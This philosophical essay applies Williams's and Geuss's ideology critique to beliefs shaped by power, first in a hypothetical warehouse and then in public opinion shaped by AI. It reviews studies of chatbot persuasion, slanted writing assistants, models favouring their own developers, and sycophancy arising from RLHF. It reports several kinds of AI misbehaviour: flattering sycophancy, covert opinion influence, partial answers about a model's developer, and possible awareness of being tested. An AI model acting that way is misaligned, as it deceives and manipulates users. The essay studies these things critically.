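Williams thought the principle was sound and that the difficulty lay in the words "produced by". In *Truth and Truthfulness*, he requires the power of the advantaged party to be the "basic cause" of the acceptance, and at one point he speaks of the sole reason why someone accepts a moral claim. If power must be the sole cause, the principle will seldom apply, because even obedient subjects usually base their acceptance partly on their own experiences. But if any contribution from power is enough, the principle discredits people's acceptance of every government that runs schools.

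He also warns critics not to infer that power produced a belief merely because the belief benefits the powerful. He thinks the principle is easy to apply when people accept racial and sexual hierarchies that disadvantage them. The justifications offered are false or, by everyone's standards, irrelevant, and it is easy to explain why the dominant group accepts them. But this case is easy partly because we already know the justifications are bad, so it gives little guidance about other cases.

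One could make the causal claim precise by asking what people would have thought without the power. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey warns that people's acceptance of their rulers may be only an artefact of power, and takes Williams to be asking whether they would still have accepted them if they had not been subject to force. This differs from asking whether they would keep the belief after learning how they got it. Suppose a woman trusts the courts because a compulsory civics course taught her to read judgments and compare them with the law. Without the course, she would have had no opinion about the courts, so her trust fails the first test. But it passes the second, because when she thinks about how she came to trust them, she sees no reason to stop.

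We can ask whether people would keep a belief after learning how they got it without isolating the effect of power from everything else that shaped the belief. As Williams says, we can tell people as long a story as we like about how they came to hold the belief, and they can judge whether anything in it is unacceptable. But we can't learn from their answers how much the power contributed. To learn that, a critic has to compare these people with similar people whom the power did not reach.

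### A version without a moral premise

As a political realist, Williams wanted to derive standards for politics from political life itself and not from a prior morality. Aytaç (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the critical theory principle doesn't fit this programme because it is an epistemic criterion, a standard for when people can go on accepting a belief after reflecting on it. On this view, the principle doesn't come from politics itself, even if the distinction between ruling people and merely dominating them does.

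Aytaç and the political theorist Enzo Rossi defend a form of ideology critique that objects to how the powerful justify their own power. They treat this as an epistemic fault, so the critic needs no moral premise. Similarly, courts don't let people judge their own cases, even if they are honest. Rulers will teach that they have a right to rule whether or not they have it, so the fact that they teach it is no evidence that they do.

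*Against Realist Ideology Critique* rejects such attempts to do without morality. If a critic shows that a justification comes from an interested party, she has shown that people need better evidence for it. She hasn't given them a reason to resist the power, which may be doing a great deal of good. Fair courts also teach citizens to respect courts, so the same fault would appear in institutions we have good reason to keep. A realist can answer that the critic only has to remove a bad justification, and that those in power must then find a better one or admit that they rely on force. But this assumes that power ought to have a justification. Williams thought this demand was inherent in politics, but someone who thinks it is a moral demand will say that the realist is still relying on a moral premise.

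### Who decides what counts as free?

People can judge freely only if nobody coerces them, so to tell whether they can, we need some idea of what counts as coercion. A socialist may think that pickers who depend on their wages can't discuss wages freely with their employer, while a libertarian may think they can as long as nobody threatens them. If each uses his own definition of free conditions, each can expect the discussion to end in his favour.

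Williams thought that nobody could solve this in advance, because we can't define improper power without looking at particular conversations. Even the force of a good argument is a kind of power. But we all know of conversations that were free enough, and two people who disagree about justice can often agree on conditions for a particular case. The socialist and the libertarian could both accept a secret ballot, open records and a promise that nobody will lose her job for what she says. These conditions express values, but they don't depend on any view about what pickers ought to earn, which is the question in dispute.

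This reply fails when the dispute is about the value of free judgment. Members of a religious order who think obedience is better than judging for themselves will see an invitation to judge freely as a temptation. The critic can still ask whether they would value obedience if they could leave without losing their families, but that question isn't neutral.

### Disclosure can mislead too

A critic who tells people where their beliefs came from chooses what to tell them and when. Suppose she tells pickers that their firm paid for a film about wages, but doesn't mention the accurate figures in it, and does this on the day the finance director gets a bonus. Many of them may drop the belief out of anger. They have changed their minds on learning its origin, as the test requires, but she has manipulated them. Researchers who tell participants that an AI system has influenced their opinions have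 to consider whether they are manipulating them in a similar way.

The critic can apply the test to her own disclosure. She can tell the pickers why she chose those facts, let the manager present the ones she left out, and ask again a month later. If most of them have gone back to the old belief, they were probably reacting to her presentation at first. If they still reject it after hearing the manager's best case, manipulation is a less likely explanation. No procedure could remove persuasion, but the test requires only that people be able to find out what has influenced them and still stand by their judgment.

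### When the distortion runs deep

People judge the origin of one belief using their other beliefs, which the same power may also have shaped. Williams saw that if we let people judge by everything they now believe, almost any belief will pass the test. If we bring in outside standards instead, the test no longer adds anything distinctive, because we are judging people by our own beliefs.

Williams also applies the critical principle to preferences. He mentions an old story that the working classes had fewer goods than their superiors but were equally satisfied, because they would not have appreciated more refined ones. He replies that if the workers lacked the taste for such goods because the people who had them made sure the workers never had the chance to acquire it, the workers' contentment can't justify the arrangement.

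Williams's remedy is to replace a single question with a process in which people start from what they believe, ask about one part of it, and use what they learn to ask about another. In the standard case, he says, most people at the start largely accept the system but grumble a good deal, and some already suspect that those who preach it do so because it suits them. An outsider's question can then set off the rest of the process.

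But the process has no fixed end. If people still hold the belief after a year, the critic can say that they need another year. Psychoanalysts face the same problem when they attribute a patient's rejection of an interpretation to resistance. The critic can avoid it only by saying beforehand what would count against her. For example, she might predict that people will change their minds more often if they hear the history, and more often if they can answer in secret. If neither prediction holds, she may still suspect that the distortion is too deep for her to reach, but the test has given her no evidence for it.

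### The claim to know better

The critic claims to know something about people's beliefs that they don't know. Lukács thought that she could know it only from a privileged standpoint. In Rosen's reconstruction, the argument is that we grasp the world only through a framework of concepts that group interests have shaped, so objectivity requires a position free of partial interests. Lukács assigned this position to the proletariat because he thought that its victory would abolish classes and that its interest was therefore everyone's.

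Few people now believe this about the proletariat, so if the reasoning were sound, the critic's standpoint would be as partial as anyone else's, which is Mannheim's paradox. Without denying that interests can distort how we see things, Rosen rejects the premise that our concepts are like spectacles we can never take off or inspect. If we can inspect them, an ordinary person can notice and correct a particular distortion without a special standpoint. For example, a picker can discover that she has been counting her colleagues' breaks but not her own, and correct this without leaving her class.

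A separate objection is that it is paternalistic for the critic to tell people what is good for them, even if she is right. Skinner agrees with Geuss that this objection is complacent. It would be strange to forbid this, since doctors constantly tell patients that they need something they don't want, and a friend may see more clearly than a drinker what gin is doing to him.

But doctors also need a patient's consent before they operate. Under the free acceptance test, people have the final say, so a critic who explains her view and waits for their answer is hardly a paternalist. She becomes one if she acts instead on the answer she thinks they would give. A union official might call a strike in the pickers' name because he is sure they would support it if they understood their position. He may be right, but he has substituted his prediction for their judgment, and he has an incentive to predict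 what suits him. The case for acting on a prediction is stronger when nobody can ask the people concerned, for instance because the regime jails anyone who answers honestly. But that is also when the critic is least able to check whether she is right.

### Putting the wages belief to the test

Suppose 60 of the 100 pickers in a warehouse believe that market wages reward contribution, and all of them have seen the firm's training film. The union and the managers agree on how to run the test. The pickers learn who made the film, that its makers would have said the same whatever the figures showed, and that pickers who hold the belief are less likely to ask for a raise. They have a month to discuss this and question both sides, and then they answer in a secret ballot.

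The film turns out to have been the only reason 45 of the 60 had for the descriptive part of the belief, that pay follows output. Those 45 now say they don't know whether it is true. Then they see the payroll and output records, which show that it is true at this firm. All 60 believe it again, this time for a good reason. Calling the belief a delusion after their first answer would have been a mistake. When the test is applied to a factual belief, people need to see the evidence for it as well as how they got it.

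No records can show whether people *deserve* to be paid according to what they add. On this question, 20 of the 60 change their minds. They say they had never thought of wages as a reward until they heard the word in the film, and they don't want to think of them that way now that they know why it was used. The other 40 keep the belief. One of them says she has carried slower colleagues for years and resents it. Another says that if effort doesn't earn people their pay, she can't see what her own ten years of effort were for. A critic may suspect that the second woman is comforting herself, but she has heard the history and still holds the belief. By the free acceptance test, the evaluative belief was ideological for the 20 and is not for the 40, although they all work in the same building and began with the same opinion.

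A manager may want to cite the original 60 as proof that the pay scale is legitimate. Williams wrote his principle for states, and a firm can't imprison anyone. But it can dismiss people, and it tells them it would be wrong to slow down in protest, so the principle applies to some extent. The union looks at a similar warehouse where the firm never showed the film and finds that only 35 of 100 pickers think the scale is deserved, so the film accounts for about 25 of the 60. Only 20 gave up the belief, so at least 5 of the people the film persuaded kept it after learning how they got it, like the woman who trusts the courts.

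The manager has about 35 pickers if he may count only those who would have accepted the scale without the film, and 40 if he may also count those who still accept it after learning about the film. Either number could be too high if fear of dismissal influenced pickers in both warehouses long before anyone asked them. The other 60 pickers would still be entitled to ask the manager for a reason, because 40 acceptances wouldn't prove to them that the scale is just.

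## What experiments show about AI systems and public opinion

The union learned how much the training film had changed opinions by looking at a warehouse that never showed it. Researchers make a similar comparison to study large language models, the programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. They randomly assign people to use a model or not, then compare the two groups' opinions.

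A critic who says that AI systems have shaped public values to suit someone's interests may rely on as many as five factual premises:

- Models lean towards some political views, and how they lean depends on who made them.
- Using a model changes people's opinions.
- People don't notice that this is happening.
- People would go back to their earlier opinions if they learned about the influence.
- Models' answers favour the companies that developed them.

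### Political leanings

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of six languages it supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive the writer seemed about the person. They used this indirect method because models often answer a direct political question differently when the wording changes.

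American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

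The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so some of the leaning probably comes from the texts available in each language. Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' choices also matter, such as which texts they train on and how they adjust the model afterwards. The title of their paper claims more than this, but they didn't measure what the people at each company believe or try to establish what caused the differences. They avoid calling any model "biased" because they doubt that there is a neutral position to measure bias from.

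Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the particular rankings are out of date. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, cite research showing that models' answers on American politics tend to lean left. There is good evidence that models lean politically and that they lean in different directions, but much weaker evidence that each one leans towards its makers' views.

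### Persuasion in conversation

In most experiments on persuasion, researchers told the model to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports one of the largest, with nearly 77,000 British participants and more than 700 political topics, according to The Spokesman-Review. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read a message it wrote, then rated their agreement again. The team varied the model, its strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant. The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. Further training could also make a model more persuasive, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes the team's warning that powerful groups with access to such training would have a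 substantial advantage in shaping public opinion.

Another 2025 study tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

These studies don't show whether a person could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes about one of ten positions on British policy, without being told whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. In the table, a human group's effect is how much further it moved people than the control conversation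 did, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups.

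AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to messages of similar length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the groups, more claims predicted larger changes in opinion.

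The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter much less. Participants who had read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. These findings are relevant to a critic in the genetic mode, who asks whether people would have formed the belief even if it were false.

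The effects faded considerably. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group gave, and professional fundraisers had persuaded people to give 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

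There is therefore good evidence that a conversation with AI can change people's opinions on a single issue, but only modest evidence that the change lasts. It may also be easier to weaken an opinion than to strengthen it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did the first but not the second.

### Ordinary use

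The experiments on deliberate persuasion test what a model can do when someone uses it as an advocate. But people usually ask a chatbot for help or information, and nobody has told it to change their minds, so these experiments don't show what happens when a student asks about a century-old strike.

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a Yale study that tested the summaries popular chatbots produce in response to simple questions about historical events. Reading the summaries influenced people's social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade anyone. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shifts subtle and notes that they could occur even when the information was accurate. An accurate summary can influence opinion through the facts it includes. For example, two accurate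 accounts of a strike might both give the number of workers who took part, while only one mentions that the police shot some of them.

This is some evidence that ordinary use can change opinions. But the effect sizes in the persuasion experiments are a poor guide to how much it changes them, because those models packed as many arguments as possible into a conversation with someone who had agreed to take part.

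### Writing with a slanted assistant

People may be less alert to an AI system's slant when it suggests how to finish their sentences than when it argues with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed both in the post and in a survey afterwards.

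Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, published a larger study in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests, some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they wrote, and some had no help. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had no help.

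That shift is about an eighth of the scale, roughly the same proportion as AI's 13 points out of 100 in the conversations. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the assistant did more than supply arguments, though people may also have paid more attention to the arguments while writing. Even the 30 percent or so who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions shifted.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and the control group didn't move.

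Few participants seemed to realize that the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. But a participant who is convinced by an argument might also deny the assistant's influence, because she considers the opinion her own conclusion.

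*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain why people might feel in control. Its evidence comes from 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. Someone writing about prisons might approve five suggestions about the cost of prison and leave out the victims of crime, whom she would have mentioned if she had written alone. The paper compares this to the way newspapers influence which topics the public considers important. It doesn't claim to establish what causes the change in opinion, and Williams-Ceci's team couldn't identify the mechanism either. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or they might just find the assistant's arguments easier to remember.

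There is fair evidence for the premise that people don't notice the influence of slanted writing assistants. But much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, who measured opinions only in the short term. It only weakly supports a claim about the assistants people use every day, which nobody has deliberately set up to favour or oppose the death penalty.

### Warning and debriefing

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted less than those of participants who weren't told about the bias. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

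DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a more specific warning had some effect. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade each person of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation. Some participants read beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against the party they supported.

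Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest one. A warning about bias in general, without naming a party, had less effect. In the transcripts, people who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

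But the warning didn't help people judge better. If the economists were right, it led some people to keep a false belief by making them distrust a chatbot that gave them good reasons to drop it.

Education might protect people from biased chatbots better than a short warning. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports on a University of Washington study in which 299 Republicans and Democrats used versions of ChatGPT, some of them biased. The biased versions swayed participants' views, and the researchers hoped that education might offer some protection. The study did not show that a course on AI would protect people, which would require teaching it to some participants and not to others.

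A critic who relies on the free acceptance test needs the premise that people would go back to their earlier opinions, which has no support so far. The most direct evidence, the debriefing in the writing experiment, counts against it. But the debriefing was only a rough version of the test, because people answered almost immediately after learning that the assistant was biased, without hearing the other side or having time to reconsider. Some may have kept the new opinion because they had thought about it and agreed, and others because they hadn't thought about it again.

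### Answers about the companies that make the models

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are lenient towards their own developers. They registered their method in advance and collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They then used 25 prompts to ask 21 of these companies' models about the stories. The prompts asked, for example, whether a story was correct, or what it showed about the company or its chief executive. Other models scored how favourable the answers were.

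To measure how much a company's models favour it, Finke and Casper compare them with other companies' models, because the news about one company may be worse than the news about its rivals. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable), a company's models average 0.5 both on stories about it and on stories about its rivals. If other companies' models average 0.4 on the first set of stories and 0.5 on the second, the company's own models are 0.1 more favourable to it than one would expect. Finke and Casper call this difference partiality and estimate it with a statistical model that also allows for the prompt and for the model that did the scoring.

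Partiality was 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic's Claude and 0.04 for OpenAI's models. Each of these results is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

In one of the most one-sided answers in the study, a user showed Grok a post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asked how to change his dealings with xAI. Grok answered that no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency. Most answers were less one-sided, and a user who saw only a few of them could hardly have detected a pattern.

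*Value Leakage* (2026) only partly agrees with these findings. In one test, models estimated the probability that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years, in prompts that mentioned either the model's own developer or another company. Claude models favoured Anthropic in their answers, but OpenAI's models were neutral and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Forecasting a bubble is a different task from discussing a scandal, so both sets of results may be correct. They suggest that we shouldn't infer a general loyalty from either task alone.

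Finke and Casper found partiality in models from four companies, and each company's newest model was the least partial. Developers may be correcting the problem, or newer models may behave better because they can tell when they are being tested. In some answers, Claude mentioned that the user might be testing whether it would believe invented documents about Anthropic.

It is also unclear why the models are partial. A company may have intended it, or it may be a side effect of training a model on text that employees wrote about their employer. Finke and Casper consider a further possibility, that a model develops a tendency to protect its developer's reputation without anyone training it to. Their data don't show which explanation is correct. We know that somebody intervened in one case, because xAI's head of engineering admitted that Grok's standing instructions had been changed to exclude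 sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A critic who claims that a company's interests explain its models' answers would need this kind of evidence for each company.

So there is good evidence that some companies' models treat bad news about their developer more gently, but not that all do. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether models' answers about AI regulation favour their developers. One of Finke and Casper's prompts asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. DeepSeek's newest model rejected the idea when the story accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting OpenAI's data, but this is one answer about one company. A proper study would first have to establish which rules each developer wants, since a large company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

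### From single issues to a society's values

People can change their minds about an issue without changing what they value. Someone may stop supporting the death penalty because she learns how often courts convict innocent people, while caring about justice as much as before.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether AI systems change people's values. The researchers asked 336 people to decide whether to change American defence spending. Those who talked with a chatbot that framed the question in terms of particular values changed their budgets more than those who talked with a neutral one. This shows that appeals to values can affect a decision, perhaps because they remind people of something they already care about. To show that the values themselves had changed, the researchers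 would have had to find the same shift in decisions about other subjects, preferably some months later. None of the other experiments measured this either, so the claim that AI systems have changed people's values is unsupported.

Extrapolating from a laboratory to a whole society is just as uncertain. Suppose one adult in ten has a single conversation like those in Hackenburg's experiments, always with a model arguing for the same policy. If 1.9 points of the effect remain after ten months, average adult opinion will have moved by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale. This could still matter in a close vote. Naaman told Science News that it would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania to change an election result.

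The real effect could be much larger if people talk with a model every week and the effects add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this. It could also be smaller, because most people wouldn't discuss housing policy for 14 minutes unless they were paid, and those who use models with opposite leanings may move in opposite directions. The effect also depends on what the conversations replace, since a voter who asks a chatbot about a tax might otherwise have read a misleading leaflet about it.

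Public debate might seem to change when opinions haven't. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study with 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers, found that AI help systematically changed how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. If many people use a model to polish their letters to a newspaper, readers could misjudge what their neighbours think.

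To measure the effect on a society, researchers would need a comparison group, like the warehouse that never showed the film. For example, a developer might change how its model answers political questions in one country several months before another. If opinions in the first country then moved away from those in the second, mainly among people who used the model, that would be much better evidence than another experiment with paid volunteers.

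## Which mode could discredit public values shaped by AI

Nobody has shown that AI systems have changed what a whole society values. A critic can still use an imaginary case to work out what she would have to prove if they had.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that when AI assistants first appear in a country, 20 percent of adults think a sensible person should follow an assistant's judgment over their own, even about what is right or how to live. Several years and five generations of models later, 74 percent think so. Before training each generation, the country's largest developer surveyed the public, and as this view spread, it made its models give firm verdicts more readily. It plans to do the same for the next generation. When people object, the developer replies that it is giving the public what the public values.

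The developer would be following a common idea of what AI systems should do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this idea as minimizing the difference between people's true preferences and a system's learned model of them.

Strong deference of this kind seems to be rare today. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Among other things, they looked for users who handed moral judgments to the assistant, for example by asking it whether they were good people. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed the severe form, in which a user systematically relies on the assistant for such judgments. The team found no evidence that anyone had adopted value judgments that weren't authentically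 their own, but could have detected this only if the user expressed some recognition of it in the same conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating deference as a fault in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and a driver with GPS is no worse off for not knowing how to navigate by the stars. So a critic can't call the 74 percent deluded merely because they defer.

Geuss published his book in 1981 and Williams died in 2003. Neither was writing about public values shaped by AI, so applying their arguments to this case means extending them.

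### An accurate survey and a circular justification

In the epistemic mode, the critic accepts the survey result, because most people really do value deferring to assistants. She objects that the developer cites this value as independent support for its design, as though people would have held it whatever models the company had built. Geuss objected to people using self-fulfilling beliefs in this way.

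A critic needs to show that the developer's justification depends on the value being independent of its influence, and that the developer's earlier models helped to produce the value. The first premise is easy to defend here, because "people want this" is a much weaker reason to build a product if the developer got people to want it. To show the second, she would have to compare people who used the models with similar people who didn't, and the existing experiments measure opinions on single issues, not values.

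Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give general reasons to expect such an influence. They review research showing that people form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many people may have only weak views about whether to trust an assistant with a moral question. This research makes the second premise plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular model.

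If the premise is true, the developer can run an accurate survey every time and still learn little about what people would have valued without its models. Suppose each new generation of models has a chance of persuading any remaining person to value deference that equals half the share of people who already do. If that share starts at 20 percent, the next generation wins over a tenth of the other 80 percent, which raises the share to 28 percent. Over the following four generations it rises to 38, 50, 62 and 74 percent. In a country that started at 10 percent, the share would reach 75 percent only two generations after the first country reached 74. Nobody could tell from the latest survey in each country that deference had started with twice as much support in one as in the other.

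The survey itself may also influence people's preferences, since Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the two figures are equivalent. A developer that asks "Do you want clear answers?" will probably find more support for firm verdicts than one that asks "Do you want a company's product to settle moral questions for you?" If a developer trains on the answers, its choice of question affects how its next models behave.

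Economists often treat purchases and time spent using a product as signs of what is good for people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related argument that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the less their choices prove about their welfare, and the more we need other evidence, such as independent measures of well-being.

If the critic establishes both premises, the developer loses its reason for the new design. The value may still be a good one, and the public has not necessarily made the same mistake as the developer.

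The public might be making mistakes of its own. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that companies present their models as neutral, when every model has a position that comes from its training texts, later adjustments and standing instructions. They add that people give models more authority than they should. Someone who defers to an assistant because she thinks it has no point of view has a false belief that a critic can correct. Others may think that deferring to machines is human nature, which would be objectification. Filk (2025), in *Ideology Critique in the Age of Algorithmic Governance*, makes a similar charge about education, where he thinks digital platforms make existing power relations look natural. But a person who knows how companies shape their models, and that people used to defer less, may defer without making either mistake.

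### Whose power deference supports

Most of the published ideology critique of AI is in the functional mode. The economist Varoufakis (2026), in *AI and the False Consciousness Trap*, argues that casually accepting that chatbots are conscious helps those who promote an ideology "functional to our techlords' exorbitant power", including their power to extract rents and poison politics. De Ruvo (2025), in *Algorithmic Objectivity as Ideology*, argues that belief in the objectivity of algorithms keeps people from seeing that Big Tech exercises power over them. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, connects critiques of language models to Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who thought ruling groups govern partly by shaping what a culture takes for common sense.

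Other critics have turned this kind of argument on the people who study AI's dangers. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) argues that ethicists who reason about ideal conditions distract attention from conflicts of interest in the industry, and so help to excuse them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports a charge by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that describing "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival helps the companies that build AI evade accountability. Their charge helps to show the limits of the functional mode, because they may be right about whom the warning serves and AI could still threaten human survival.

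A critic of deference has to show whose power it supports. Suppose a warehouse picker asks an assistant whether to sign a petition for higher pay, and does what it tells her. If most of her colleagues do the same, whoever controls the assistant's answers has a good deal of power over the dispute. That may be the developer, or her employer if the employer supplies the assistant and writes its instructions. If the pickers use several assistants that give conflicting advice, nobody may have that power.

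Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, give a reason to worry about the developers. A few companies control the systems that produce a growing share of the stories, images and ideas from which people learn what they could become. People also meet much of this material in private conversations, which the public can't discuss as it would a film or an advertisement. But to prove that a developer has power over people's decisions, and not only a large share of the market, the critic would have to show that people act differently when the developer changes its model.

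Deference might also help people who have nothing to do with AI. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026) argues that struggles against oppression begin when people reflect critically on their own experience, and that people who leave judgment to chatbots also leave it to them to question norms and power relations. If so, deference could protect an employer who has never spoken to the developer. But this depends on what assistants tell people. A picker who would never have questioned her pay on her own might start to after asking a chatbot about it.

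The critic must then say why the power is illegitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes how, and for what ends, someone uses power from what entitles them to it. A developer therefore can't establish its right to guide people by showing that its advice is good, nor can a critic disprove that right just by collecting examples of bad advice.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers one answer, arguing that private companies now set norms for speech, visibility and access on a massive scale, often outside the institutions that the public recognizes as sources of authority. Sharma and colleagues' comparison with doctors suggests another. Doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their health, which is why they receive ethical training and have to respect their patients' autonomy. A critic could argue that a developer whom most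 people trust with moral questions has similar influence without similar duties.

Many people would accept these as reasons to regulate developers. But if the problem is that developers lack duties, a government could impose some without changing what the public values. To object to the value itself, the critic has to apply something like Geuss's test and show that people would stop valuing deference if they knew whose power it supports.

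### Whether the value exists because it pays

A stronger functional claim is that people value deference *because* their doing so serves the developer. To support this claim, the critic needs a mechanism by which the developer's gain causes people to hold that value. Companies may create one when they train models on users' approval or choose models by revenue.

Companies usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the company uses those predictions as a reward when it trains the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this could make assistants sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. If people tend to prefer answers that share their premises, the second model's predictions will favor agreement, and training on them makes the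 assistant agree even when the user is wrong.

Something like this has happened at least once. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes a developer's explanation for a sycophantic update. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", the part of training that had limited sycophancy.

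There is also evidence that the effect is usually weaker than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that the answers people preferred were only modestly more validating on average, often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues got mixed results for the wider set of behaviours they studied, which includes giving firm moral verdicts to people who ask for them. Users gave conversations with these behaviours a thumbs-up more often than average. But using a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts hardly changed the share of answers that encouraged people to hand over their judgment.

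A sycophantic assistant defers to its user, whereas users in the imaginary case defer to the assistant. Sycophancy could still lead users to defer, since people may trust an adviser who usually agrees with them. But they would then follow its advice mainly where it matched their own opinion, so the developer would gain little power over their decisions. The developer would gain more power on questions where users had no opinion yet.

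Revenue could shape public values more directly. Suppose the developer tests two versions of a model, one that gives verdicts and one that asks users what they think. People use the first on five days a week and the second on four, so the developer keeps the first. After several rounds of this, people may have come to value deference because the models that encouraged it earned more, although nobody at the company wanted the public to defer. This would be the kind of feedback mechanism Elster asked for.

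*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes another possibility, that an AI system may acquire a hidden incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. People who always follow the system's advice would be very easy to predict.

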